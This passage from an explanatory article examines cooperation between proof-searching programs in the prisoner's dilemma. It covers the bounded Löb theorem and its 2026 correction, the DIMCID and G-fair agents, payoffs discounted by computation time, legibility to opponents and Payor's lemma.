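The definition does not depend on programming language or coding style, and a G-fair agent may also cooperate for other reasons. CooperateBot is G-fair because it always cooperates, so a G-fair program can still be exploited. CliqueBot is not G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even though there is a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates with it.

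Critch proved that if G is large enough, then for any two G-fair agents A_k and B_k there is a number r such that A_m and B_n cooperate whenever m and n are both greater than r. The condition on G is G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), where f satisfies the growth condition of the bounded theorem and grows more slowly than k. If E is linear, f(k) can be (log k)², and the condition becomes G(ℓ) > 6ℓ². An agent facing a program of 10,000 symbols would then be allowed a little over 600 million symbols in addition to its basic budget.

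To prove this, Critch takes p(k) to be the statement "for all m and n greater than k, A_m and B_n cooperate with each other". Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Applying it to one particular pair m and n gives a proof that A_m cooperates with B_n, with a length of at most

4f(k) + 2 log m + log n + a constant.

Since A_m's code contains the number m, it is more than log m symbols long. B_n's allowance for reading that code is therefore more than 6f(m) symbols, enough to cover 4f(k) + 2 log m. Its basic budget of n symbols covers the rest. The proof is therefore short enough to make B_n cooperate, and the same reasoning applies to A_m. So for large k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. By the bounded theorem, p(k) then holds for every k above some threshold.

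The agents do not have to use the same proof system. *Intuitive cooperation* notes that programs without limits can cooperate as long as both systems include basic arithmetic. Critch's definition similarly allows an agent to search for proofs in a stronger system than S, provided that a short enough proof in S is always enough to make it cooperate.

### Defection from the same argument

The bounded theorem applies to any statement that becomes true when it has a short proof, including statements about defection. Let p(k) be "CupodBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)". If this has a proof of at most k symbols, CupodBot(k) finds one and defects. S can verify this for all k, so two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other. As the budget grows, the outcome changes in opposite directions for the two kinds of program:

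| | Budget too small for the proof | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Two DupocBots | both defect, payoff 1 each | both cooperate, payoff 2 each |
| Two CupodBots | both cooperate, payoff 2 each | both defect, payoff 1 each |

With a large budget, neither kind of program reaches its default move when it plays a copy of itself, so the outcome depends on which statement the program tries to prove.

An agent called DIMCID(k) ("defect if my cooperation implies your defection") shows that the theorem can lead to defection even when the opponent always cooperates. Critch and colleagues described it in 2022:

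```
DIMCID(k), given the source code of an opponent:
    for each string s of at most k symbols, in alphabetical order:
        if s is a proof in S that
           "if DIMCID(k)(opponent) = C, then opponent(DIMCID(k)) = D":
            return D
    return C
```

For every opponent there is a budget above which DIMCID defects, so with enough time it behaves exactly like DefectBot. Critch and colleagues gave an example in which DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other, which Duclaux and colleagues proved wrong. The example seems right because DIMCID appears to defect only when cooperating would leave its owner with 0, and CooperateBot never defects.

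To see why, let p(k) be the statement "DIMCID(k) defects against this opponent", and suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. If DIMCID defects, then "DIMCID cooperates" is false, and an implication with a false premise is true. A few more lines therefore turn the proof of p(k) into a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects". For large k, this longer proof still has fewer than k symbols, so DIMCID finds a proof of the implication and defects. So for large k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. By the bounded theorem, p(k) is then true for all large k. The argument doesn't use the opponent's move, so DIMCID defects even against CooperateBot, where its owner gets 3 and CooperateBot's owner gets 0.

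Soundness does not prevent this, because the implication DIMCID proves is true. It is true only because DIMCID defects, so it gives no information about the opponent. CIMCIC avoids the problem because it cooperates when its search succeeds, which makes the premise of the implication it proved true.

Duclaux and colleagues also used the result to settle what happens when DupocBot plays against DIMCID, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. With large budgets, DIMCID defects. DupocBot therefore finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, so it defects too.

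The refuted example also conflicts with Critch's earlier writing. On his blog, he had described IndignationBot, which defects if and only if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect if IndignationBot cooperates. DIMCID follows the same rule. In the post announcing his bounded theorem, Critch wrote that IndignationBot with a limited search defects against CooperateBot "and everyone else, for that matter". He also suspected that similar effects could arise outside formal logic, perhaps even in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning, but said this would be much harder to make precise.

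### How secure is the theorem?

Critch and colleagues assume that the proof system S can express computable functions, write numbers compactly, use abbreviations, and verify a proof of n symbols with a proof whose length is at most a constant times n. The last assumption means that E is linear. Critch had argued earlier that E should be linear because checking each line of a proof mainly requires comparing strings. He called this a reasonable expectation for practical theorem provers but did not prove it. His statement of the bounded theorem allows E to grow faster, as long as f grows fast enough to match.

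Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that Critch's proof might be correct but doubted that it was useful to programmers. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are also true in "non-standard" number systems, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number, and no set of axioms of this kind can exclude these systems. If the threshold k̂ were one of the extra elements, every budget a programmer could choose would be below it, and two real DupocBots might never cooperate. This objection seems to fail because Critch chooses k̂ outside S, by comparing how fast ordinary functions grow, so k̂ is an ordinary number. S's proof about k̂ is an ordinary finite string, and because S is sound, the proof's conclusion holds for ordinary budgets.

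A more serious problem came to light in 2026. Levine reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, found a gap in the published proof of the bounded theorem while checking a related open problem, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis that July. Levine does not explain the change in detail, but he mentions the "internal domination" that the theorem requires and a "repaired cooperation argument". One function dominates another if it stays above the other from some point on. The change is most likely that S itself must now be able to prove that f grows fast enough, whereas the 2016 version required only that this be true.

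The proof needs the stronger condition because S itself must prove that the combined proof of p(k) is shorter than f(k), and S cannot prove every true statement about how functions grow.

The following example, which is not from the literature, shows that the 2016 version can fail without this condition. Define f(k) as k if no string of at most k symbols is a proof in S of 2 + 2 = 3, and as 0 otherwise. Because S is sound, f(k) always equals k, so f grows fast enough. Let p(k) be the statement 2 + 2 = 3 for every k. S can prove that 2 + 2 = 3 never has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. If f(k) = k, the definition of f rules out such a proof, and if f(k) = 0, the proof would have to be empty. The premise of □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) is therefore always false, so S proves the implication for all k. The 2016 theorem would then imply that S proves 2 + 2 = 3. The corrected version avoids this conclusion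 because S cannot prove that f keeps growing. That would require S to prove that 2 + 2 = 3 has no proof, and hence that S is consistent.

For two DupocBots the correction makes little difference, because f(k) is k and S can easily prove that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k. Duclaux and colleagues proved the bounded theorem for this choice of f in their own version of Peano arithmetic and verified the proof in Lean. Levine had described an earlier Lean proof as using a "bespoke proof calculus", so the later work brings the result closer to standard logic. The complete Lean development has about 159,000 lines. Language models wrote most of them, but Lean checks every step, and the development adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones.

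Duclaux and colleagues did not have to assume any of the four conditions. Two of them hold because of how they set up the system, and their proof does not use abbreviations. In place of the linear bound on E, they proved a polynomial bound of degree 16. This is much weaker, but it is enough because S has to verify only proofs whose length is a power of log k. The sixteenth power of that length is still a power of log k, so it is less than k when k is large enough.

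The weaker bound has a greater effect on Critch's theorem about G-fair agents. If E grew like n¹⁶, f would have to grow faster than (log k)¹⁶, and the search allowance G(ℓ) would have to exceed 6ℓ¹⁶. For an opponent with 10,000 symbols of code, the allowance would have to be more than 6 × 10⁶⁴ symbols, compared with about 600 million if E is linear. However, the degree of 16 is only an upper bound, and a more efficient way of verifying proofs could lower it.

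## How much time do the agents need?

The *threshold budget* of a pair of programs is the smallest budget such that the pair cooperates at that budget and at every larger one. DupocBot and CooperateBot are the easiest pair to analyse because CooperateBot's move does not depend on a search.

### DupocBot against CooperateBot

DupocBot(k) has to prove the statement "CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k)". CooperateBot returns C whatever it reads, so S can prove this for all k at once, in a proof of some fixed length N. Applying the general result to one particular k adds a constant number of symbols, plus about log k symbols to write k in binary. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that DupocBot(k) finds a proof and cooperates once k exceeds N plus the number of added symbols.

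If the proof takes 10,000 symbols, not counting the budget k, the threshold budget is 10,014, because a number of that size has 14 binary digits. Doubling the budget lengthens the proof by only one symbol, so DupocBot also cooperates at every larger budget.

This depends on writing numbers in binary. In the traditional notation of arithmetic, 5 is SSSSS0, where S means "the number after", so writing k takes k + 1 symbols. DupocBot(k) has to prove a statement that contains k, and in this notation the statement alone would be too long for the budget. DupocBot would then defect against CooperateBot at every budget.

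Raising DupocBot's budget past the threshold lowers its owner's payoff against CooperateBot from 3 to 2. A larger budget helps only against opponents that cooperate in return, such as another DupocBot.

Nobody has published the exact value of N. Duclaux and colleagues rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which S can prove any statement that is true in every number system satisfying S's axioms. The theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't show how long it is. N must exceed the length of the statement being proved, since a proof contains that statement. The estimate by Critch, Dennis and Russell suggests that a billion symbols is more than enough.

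### Two DupocBots

The bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two DupocBots have a threshold budget, but its proof repeatedly uses the fact that one length is smaller than another "for large k". How large k must be depends on several constants, including the length of the general proof of the self-referring statement ψ(k) and how much longer a proof becomes when S verifies it. To calculate these constants, somebody would have to write out the whole argument in the symbols of S. Duclaux and colleagues instead use the completeness theorem again to show that S can prove the premise "if there is a short proof that DupocBot cooperates, it cooperates".

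A rough estimate, which is not from the literature, shows how much the constants matter. If ψ(k) has a proof of L symbols, the combined proof that DupocBot cooperates takes about L + E(L) symbols, where E(L) is the length needed to verify the first proof inside S. Suppose L is 20,000. If E(L) is 10L, a budget of about 220,000 symbols is enough. If E(L) is L¹⁶, matching the degree of the bound that Duclaux and colleagues proved, the budget has to be about 6.6 × 10⁶⁸ symbols.

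Such figures are only upper limits, because S may have a shorter proof. Observing two DupocBots cooperate at one budget would not reveal the threshold either. "DupocBot(1,000) cooperates with itself" and "DupocBot(1,001) cooperates with itself" are different statements, and a short proof of one does not guarantee a short enough proof of the other.

### Unequal budgets

Suppose DupocBot(m) plays against DupocBot(n), and m is too small for DupocBot(m) to find the proof it needs. DupocBot(m) then defects. The statement "DupocBot(m) cooperates" is false, so S has no proof of it, and DupocBot(n) defects too, however large n is. Each owner gets 1, so the owner of DupocBot(n) gains nothing from the opponent's lack of time.

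Two agents with large budgets can cooperate even if the budgets are unequal. The bounded theorem implies this for budgets in a fixed ratio. Let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) and DupocBot(1,000k) cooperate", and suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. A few more lines turn it into a proof that DupocBot(k) cooperates, or into a proof that DupocBot(1,000k) does. For large k, each of these proofs still has fewer than k symbols, so each program finds the proof it needs and p(k) is true. By the bounded theorem, the two programs then cooperate for all large k. The same argument works for budgets of k and k², since writing k² takes only about twice as many symbols as writing k.

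It fails if one budget is too large for the other program to write down. Critch designed the G-fair agents to handle this case.

### Levine's open problem

In September 2026, Levine posed the problem of finding the missing numbers. Löb's theorem says that if S proves □P → P, then S also proves P. Levine asks how much longer the second proof has to be. Write |P| for the length of the statement P. The task is to find the smallest function F for which the following always holds:

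if □P → P has a proof of at most a symbols, then P has a proof of at most F(a, |P|) symbols.

A polynomial upper bound with explicit constants would turn the argument, in Levine's words, "from a possibility theorem into a budget". For example, if F were at most 50(a + |P|)², a programmer who had a proof of the premise could calculate a sufficient length for the proof of P.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Levine proposes choosing one proof system and one way of coding statements as numbers, checking the growth condition in the corrected bounded theorem, and calculating an explicit threshold for two DupocBots. Levine also suggests an experiment that could come first, in which a programmer writes two specific agents that search for proofs in a weak system, runs them at increasing budgets, and records the smallest budget at which they cooperate. Repeating this for a family of agents would give some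 evidence on whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of their code.

Nobody appears to have published an answer. The closest result is Duclaux and colleagues' polynomial bound on how long S needs to verify a proof. The rest of the usual proof of Löb's theorem is a few routine steps, so F should be polynomial in their system too. But a bound of degree 16 or more would be too weak to give a useful budget, and they don't give an explicit threshold. Levine's question also asks for the *smallest* F, which would require showing that no shorter proofs exist.

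How the time threshold grows with code length probably depends on which agents the family includes. A program of a few hundred symbols can run a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps and choose its move from the result. If the calculation has no shortcut, a proof of the program's move may have to go through every step. Adding a few symbols to the program can double the number of steps, so the threshold could grow exponentially. Polynomial growth is more plausible for agents that do little except search for proofs.

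### Finding a proof and checking one

Even with an exact threshold, a programmer would not know how many seconds the agents need to search through all the strings. The table assumes an alphabet of 20 symbols and a computer that checks a trillion strings per second.

| Budget k | Strings to try | Time for a complete search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹³ | 10 seconds |
| 15 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 year |
| 20 | 10²⁶ | 3 million years |
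| 200 | 10²⁶⁰ | 5 × 10²⁴⁰ years |

Each extra symbol multiplies the time by 20, so a computer a million times faster could handle fewer than five more symbols in the same time. Twenty symbols are hardly enough to state that the opponent cooperates, let alone to prove it.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The same computer could check a supplied proof of 200 symbols in far less than a second, and one of a billion symbols in perhaps a few minutes. If the opponent's programmer supplied a proof, DupocBot would not need to search.

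A better search method could skip most of the useless strings. But no known method finds every short proof in time that grows polynomially with the proof's length, and such a method would imply that P = NP, which is an open question. A programmer could instead use a fast method that sometimes misses proofs. The agent would still be unexploitable, since it would cooperate only after finding a valid proof. But the argument for cooperation between two DupocBots requires that each program finds a proof whenever a short enough one exists, and S may be unable to prove that an unreliable search does so.

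Duclaux and colleagues call the search possible in principle but impractical, so they prove theorems about its result instead of running the programs. In their Lean code, the result of a search step depends on whether a short enough proof exists, which a mathematician can often determine without trying any strings. The claim that two DupocBots cooperate at large budgets is based on such theorems, because DupocBot, as written, would take longer to finish than anyone could wait.

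### Discounting payoffs by computation time

Under a fixed time limit, a program's running time doesn't affect the player's payoff as long as the program meets the deadline. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) instead reduces the payoff gradually. If a player's program takes t steps, the player's payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests about 1 − 10⁻¹² for current computers. A million steps then reduce the payoff by a millionth, while a trillion steps reduce it to 37% of its original value. A player whose program never stops gets nothing, so there is no need for a separate deadline.

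Mutual cooperation can still be an equilibrium under this rule. Fortnow uses programs that compare texts, as CliqueBot does. If the opponent's program is the expected one, they play the agreed move. Otherwise they simulate the opponent and choose the move that gives it the lowest payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that move is always D, so CliqueBot is enough without the simulation. If comparing the texts takes 10,000 steps, each owner loses only about 0.00000002 from a payoff of 2. An owner who submits a different program gets at most 1, so cooperation remains the better choice as long as 2δᵗ is more than 1, which allows about 690 billion steps.

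Fortnow's theorem also covers agreements to randomise. For example, the players could agree that both cooperate with probability 3/4 and that only Column cooperates otherwise. Row would then get 2.25 on average and Column 1.5, before discounting. Each owner puts a random string in their program, and the two strings together determine the moves. Neither owner can change the odds as long as the other's string is random.

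Fortnow does not analyse agents that search for proofs, but the rule severely affects DupocBot. At one string per step, 690 billion steps are only enough to search all strings of up to nine symbols. With a budget of 200, DupocBot would still defect against DefectBot, but only after so many steps that discounting would have shrunk its owner's payoff of 1 to almost nothing. The owner is therefore no longer guaranteed at least 1, even though DupocBot still never cooperates with a defector.

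A much faster search would not make two DupocBots an equilibrium. If time spent searching lowers an owner's payoff at all, the owner gains by submitting CooperateBot instead, because it makes the same move without searching and the other DupocBot still cooperates with it. The new pair is not an equilibrium either, because DupocBot's owner could switch to DefectBot and get 3. Two CliqueBots avoid this problem because CliqueBot defects against CooperateBot. A proof-based agent would likewise have to treat CooperateBot worse than DupocBot to give the other owner a reason to submit an agent that searches.

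Fortnow gives an example of the same effect in another game, where Row can get at most 1 and can guarantee that payoff by choosing a certain move immediately. An agreement that requires Row to compute anything first fails, because Row would save time by making that move instead.

### Charging for computation

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) develops a more general model in which each player chooses a machine, and the machine's complexity affects the payoffs. Complexity can mean running time, memory or program length. In one example, a player has to decide whether a number is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and giving up earns $1. If computation didn't affect the payoff, the player should always work out the answer. But a correct answer earns only $1 more than giving up, so the player should give up when the number is so large that the computation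 would lower the payoff by more than $1.

In their basic model the machines do not read each other's code, so the opponent's move cannot depend on which machine a player chose. A machine also needs no more time to output D than to output C. Defection therefore still dominates in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and penalizing computation does not produce cooperation without access to source code.

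Halpern and Pass note that suitable costs can make any computable strategy dominant. With the payoffs used here, a penalty of more than one unit for defecting would make cooperation the better move in every case. But the penalty changes the payoffs, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Halpern and Pass discuss the objection that costs chosen in this way could explain any behaviour, and reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not the best, because switching takes effort.

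Their own explanation of cooperation concerns a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. The strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A player facing it could gain by defecting in the last round, but would have to keep count of the rounds, which takes memory. If using memory lowers a player's payoff and later payoffs count for less, then in a long enough game the player would lose more by counting than it would gain by defecting, so both players keep to tit for tat. This does not explain cooperation in the one-shot game, where there are no rounds to count.

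The idea of weighing a search against its cost does apply to programs that read each other's code. The following calculation is not from Halpern and Pass. Suppose an owner is choosing between DupocBot and DefectBot, and DupocBot's search costs c units whatever the opponent. A fraction r of opponents are DupocBots with large enough budgets, a fraction s always cooperate, and the rest always defect. Compared with DefectBot, DupocBot's owner gains one unit against each DupocBot, loses one unit against each unconditional cooperator, and pays c every time. DupocBot is the better choice only if

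r > s + c.

DupocBot is worthwhile even if there are only a few other DupocBots, provided that searching doesn't reduce its payoff and no agent cooperates unconditionally. It is never worthwhile if the search reduces its payoff by more than one unit.

If c is small, two DupocBots are close to an equilibrium, because an owner who switches to CooperateBot gains only c. Halpern and Pass suggest that players will not bother to switch when the gain is smaller than the effort of switching. This may apply if everyone can download DupocBot for free, but CooperateBot is so short that writing it takes almost no effort.

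Halpern and Pass also assume that players know how much running each machine would reduce their payoff, and they subtract nothing for the work of finding the best machine. To use the condition r > s + c, an owner would need to know the threshold budget for two DupocBots and how long a search up to that budget takes.

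## How does being easy to predict bring about cooperation?

DupocBot defects unless it can prove in time that its opponent will cooperate, so an opponent whose cooperation takes too long to prove gains nothing from it. An agent is *easy to predict* if its move has a proof short enough to fit within its opponent's budget. Forum authors call such agents "legible".

### What a short proof is worth

Suppose an owner expects to meet DupocBot(10⁹). If the owner's program cooperates but no proof of this fits into a billion symbols, DupocBot defects and the owner gets 0. Submitting DefectBot instead would earn 1, so an owner without a short proof of cooperation gets at most 1. With such a proof, both programs cooperate and the owner gets 2. The owner should therefore be willing to sacrifice up to one unit of payoff to make the program's cooperation easy to predict. If only a fraction r of the likely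 opponents are DupocBots, and the others treat the program no differently from DefectBot, the most the owner should sacrifice falls to r units.

Two programs can behave identically and still earn different payoffs. CooperateBot returns C at once. A second program, called RoundaboutBot here, starts from a fixed number, applies a scrambling rule to it a trillion times, and returns C if the result is even and D if it is odd. The result is even, so RoundaboutBot also cooperates with everyone, and a fast computer can run it within a few hours. But if the calculation has no shortcut, a proof that RoundaboutBot cooperates has to follow all trillion steps. DupocBot(10⁹) cannot find such a proof, so it defects against RoundaboutBot.

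| | Owner's payoff | DupocBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot against DupocBot(10⁹) | 2 | 2 |
| RoundaboutBot against DupocBot(10⁹) | 0 | 3 |

Showing that a calculation has no shortcut is usually hard, but swapping LateDefectBot's two moves gives an example that does not require it. The swapped program searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will cooperate, and defects if it finds one. Because S is sound, no such proof exists, so the program always cooperates and DupocBot(k) always defects against it.

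DupocBot's owner earns more against RoundaboutBot than against CooperateBot, and so has no reason to help with the analysis. The owner of the cooperating program has to do that work.

### Cooperation that depends on the opponent

CooperateBot is as easy to predict as a cooperating program can be, but DefectBot gets 3 against it. More careful opponents also exploit it. Barasz and colleagues describe PrudentBot, which has no search limit and cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. To prove the second condition, PrudentBot may assume that its proof system is consistent. Without this assumption, it could not prove that FairBot, the unlimited version of DupocBot, defects against DefectBot.

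The table gives the owner's payoff for three programs that are all easy to predict, against opponents with no time limit.

| Owner's program | Against FairBot | Against DefectBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 |

FairBot does at least as well as the other two programs against each of these opponents. Its owner benefits because opponents can prove something like "it cooperates if you do". An opponent that can prove a program cooperates whatever happens has no reason to cooperate in return. A reader of *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), a forum post, compares conditional cooperation to an assurance contract, in which people promise to fund a project only if enough others do. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project gets its money.

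A program that cooperates only after finding a proof also has an advantage over one that cooperates for other reasons, because S can verify that proof. If FairBot cooperates, S can therefore prove that it does. For DupocBot the proof's length matters, because if DupocBot acts on a proof of n symbols, S needs about E(n) symbols to verify it and conclude that DupocBot cooperates, where E is the proof expansion function from Critch's theorem. If E(n) is 10n, an opponent with ten times the budget DupocBot used is sure to reach that conclusion.

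Payor (2023), in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, argues that the exact wording of the condition matters. Write A for "Alice's program cooperates" and B for "Bob's program cooperates". CIMCIC, the agent that cooperates if its cooperation implies the opponent's, looks for a proof of A → B. But if Bob's program searches for proofs, it responds to a proof that Alice's program cooperates, and not to the cooperation itself. If Alice's program might also cooperate for some reason that Bob's cannot prove, A → B may be false. Payor therefore has Alice's program look for a proof of

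□A → B,

which means "if there is a proof that Alice's program cooperates, Bob's program cooperates". If Bob submits FairBot, this statement is simply a description of FairBot's rule, so Alice's program proves it at once.

### Code that leaves less to prove

The most direct way to make a program easy to predict is to simplify it. In Critch's theorem about G-fair agents, the search allowance grows with the square of the opponent's code length if E is linear, so shortening a program from 10,000 symbols to 1,000 cuts the allowance its opponents need by 99%. But a short program can still be hard to predict, as RoundaboutBot is, and a longer program whose parts each do one simple thing may have a much shorter proof.

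A program is also easier to predict if it acts on the first suitable proof it finds. Suppose an agent finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, but keeps looking for a proof that it could safely defect. To show that the agent cooperates, the opponent must also prove that this further search will fail, which usually takes a much longer proof. DupocBot returns C as soon as it finds one proof, so the opponent only has to show that a short enough proof exists. The drawback is that DupocBot's owner gets 2 against CooperateBot, where a more thorough program might get 3. A programmer could compromise by setting a small fixed limit on the further search, so that the opponent knows how much it has to rule out.

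### Supplying the proof

A programmer who already has a proof that their program cooperates can attach it to the code. DupocBot could then check the attached string before trying any others, which would save it an enormous amount of searching. Its move would stay the same, because that depends only on whether a short enough proof exists, so the theorems about two DupocBots still apply. Attaching a supposed proof of a false statement does no harm, because DupocBot would find the faulty line and ignore the string.

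The programmer can put the attached proof in a comment in the program's text. So that the proof doesn't have to describe a text containing itself, it shows that any program with these instructions cooperates, whatever its comment contains. DupocBot then fills in the actual comment to get a proof about this particular program. The completed proof is about twice as long as the attached one because it contains the attached proof twice, once as the argument and once as the comment.

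A real deadline makes the problem harder, because if the attached string were invalid, DupocBot would have no time for the full search and would have to defect. Its move would then depend on what its opponent had attached. If both programs worked this way, each attached proof would have to show that the other was valid. They could not both do this by quoting each other in full, because each proof would then be longer than the other. The two proofs would need some form of self-reference, as in the proof of Löb's theorem, and nobody appears to have worked this out for attached proofs.

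### Reasoning in a weaker system

An opponent may follow every step of an agent's reasoning and still have no grounds for accepting the conclusion. In *Being legible to other agents by committing to using weaker reasoning systems*, Mennen considers an agent A₁ that reasons in a sound system T₁ and an agent A₂ that reasons in T₂, where T₁ proves that T₂ is sound. A₂ cannot prove that T₁ is sound. If it could, T₂ would also prove everything T₁ proves, including the soundness of T₂. T₂ would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

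Mennen's solution is for A₁ to use only a weaker system T₃, which T₂ can prove sound, whenever A₁ wants A₂ to rely on its conclusions. For example, if T₂ is Peano arithmetic, T₃ could be a finite subset of its axioms, since Peano arithmetic can prove each such subset sound. A₂ also has to know that A₁ has restricted itself in this way, so Mennen suggests that A₁ make the decision early enough for A₂ to simulate A₁ up to that point.

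DupocBot does not need this restriction if the opponent cooperates whenever it finds a certain proof, because DupocBot then only has to verify that the proof exists. The restriction helps if the opponent has two rules and follows whichever applies first. For example, it might cooperate if it finds a proof that the other player cooperates, and defect if it finds a proof that the other player defects. Proving that this opponent cooperates requires ruling out that it first finds a proof that the other player defects. If the opponent reasons in T₃, Peano arithmetic can rule this out by proving that T₃ never proves a false statement, but this argument is not available if the opponent reasons in T₁.

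*Comparing Payor & Löb* describes a similar difficulty for agents that look for the best outcome they can prove would follow from each action, then choose the action whose provable outcome is best. Whether two such agents cooperate can depend on which proof systems they use, even if each agent is confident that both systems are sound. FairBot is less sensitive to this choice, since two FairBots cooperate as long as both systems include basic arithmetic.

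Mennen applies the method to a version of Newcomb's problem. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box that holds a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open one. The agent has more computing power than the predictor but is not sure that the predictor reasons soundly. If the predictor wants the agent to take only the closed box, it can commit to a weak logical system that the agent knows to be sound. It then simulates the agent and predicts the choice that the simulated agent makes, which requires very little logic. The agent simulates the predictor up to the point where it commits to this system, concludes that the prediction will be correct, and takes only the closed box.

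His other example is an agent that builds successors and leaves them notes. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each later system add the statement that the previous one is sound. An agent using T₆ can prove that a successor using T₅ reasons soundly, but the successor cannot accept everything its predecessor proved. The agent therefore labels each note with the weakest system in which it checked the contents. A successor using T₅ can accept a note labelled T₃ without proving it again. Similarly, more opponents can accept an attached proof if it uses a weaker system.

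A reader of Mennen's post asked how an agent would know that the other agent used a more limited system. This is less of a problem in the prisoner's dilemma between programs, because each program receives the other's code and can determine from it which system the other uses.

### Payor's lemma

Payor's preferred condition, □A → B, is closely related to a result that Critch published in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) and credits to James Payor. For any statement x,

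if S ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then S ⊢ x.

Let x be "both programs cooperate". Suppose each program cooperates if it finds a proof that "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate". S can verify from the source code that such a proof would make both programs cooperate. This satisfies the condition of the lemma, so S proves x.

The proof uses two facts about S. If S proves a statement, S also proves that the statement has a proof. And if S proves φ → ψ, then S also proves □φ → □ψ. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) sets out the six steps:

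1. S proves x → (□x → x), because an implication is true whenever its conclusion is true.
2. S therefore proves □x → □(□x → x). A proof of x needs only a few more lines to become a proof of □x → x.
3. By assumption, S proves □(□x → x) → x.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □x → x.
5. S has now proved □x → x, so S also proves □(□x → x).
6. Lines 3 and 5 together give x.

Critch (2023) explains the proof in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* by calling a group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that it cooperates. Suppose the members cooperate once they have proved that the group is trustworthy. A proof that the group cooperates would also prove that it is trustworthy, so the members would cooperate. Hence the group is trustworthy. This argument proves that the group is trustworthy, so the members cooperate.

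The same reasoning works for three agents that use different proof systems. Critch writes E for "all three cooperate" and □_E for "all three systems prove". Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □_E E → E. If all three systems prove □_E E → E, all three agents cooperate, so the lemma's condition holds with □_E in place of □.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one doesn't need a statement constructed to refer to its own proofs. It also doesn't need S itself to prove □x → □□x, the statement that if x has a proof, then □x has one too. Critch counts about six lines of logic in this proof, compared with about 18 in an argument that begins by proving Löb's theorem. However, the programs' budgets are in symbols, and the number of lines is a poor guide to the number of symbols.

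The lemma leads to no new behaviour if the agents can search forever. A comment on Critch's post considers an agent that cooperates exactly when □(□A → B) holds. If there is a proof of B, a few more lines turn it into a proof of □A → B, so the agent cooperates. Conversely, if the agent cooperates, S can prove that it does, and combining this with □A → B gives a proof of B. The agent therefore cooperates exactly when B has a proof, just as FairBot does, and is unexploitable for the same reason.

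Payor had hoped that his constructions would apply where Löb's theorem does not. While writing them up, he found that he could also use their central mechanism to prove Löb's theorem, and he wrote that his explanation of the difference "has broken". He said in a later note that he still thought the constructions were better founded but could not yet explain why.

The two results may differ more for agents that use probabilities. According to Löb's theorem, if S proves that its proof of x would be reliable, it also proves x. Probabilities do not behave like this because, as *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out, someone can be confident that their estimate of x is accurate and still think x unlikely. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* proposes a version of the lemma for uncertain reasoners, but *Payor's Lemma*, a forum reference page last edited in May 2026, still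 says that cooperation under uncertainty would follow if this approach worked.

### The lemma with a time limit

A commenter on Critch's post asked what the lemma meant for agents with limited time. Someone replied with the conjecture that x has a medium-length proof if there is a short proof that x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that a short proof of x would make x true". They had not yet written out the calculation.

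The conjecture appears to be correct. Replace the condition of the lemma by

□_ℓ(□_s x → x) → x,

where ℓ is larger than s. Step 2 still works if ℓ leaves room for the few lines that it adds to a proof of s symbols. In step 5, S has to verify the proof of line 4. If that proof has n symbols, and n is at most ℓ, this takes about E(n) symbols. So x has a proof of about E(n) symbols plus the length of the proof of the condition. There is no need to let the budget grow until one function overtakes another, as in the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

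But an agent that followed this rule could be exploited. Suppose it plays against DefectBot, so that "both cooperate" is false. As in the example of 2 + 2 = 3, S can prove the implication "if 'both cooperate' has a proof of at most s symbols, both cooperate" by checking every string of up to s symbols and finding no such proof. If ℓ is large enough for this check, the agent finds a proof of the implication and cooperates with DefectBot, and its owner gets 0. One reader raised this objection to the unlimited agents, which would also cooperate if they proved that no argument for cooperation existed. The reply was that S can never prove this about arguments of every length. S can prove it about arguments up to a fixed length, so the objection applies to agents with a deadline.

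Another comment on Critch's post proposes an agent that avoids this by making the limit in the premise longer than the limit on the search:

```
A_k, given the source code of an opponent:
    for i = 1, 2, ..., k:
        for each string s of at most i symbols:
            if s is a proof in S that
               "if 'A_k cooperates' has a proof of at most i + C symbols,
                then the opponent cooperates":
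                return C
    return D
```

A_k searches for longer and longer proofs that its opponent cooperates. In a proof of i symbols, it may assume that its own cooperation can be proved within i + C symbols, where C is a constant (in the last lines, C is the cooperative move). The comment argues that this assumption is safe. If A_k finds such a proof, it cooperates, and proving that it cooperates takes only a constant number of further steps. The assumption is therefore true, so the opponent does cooperate.

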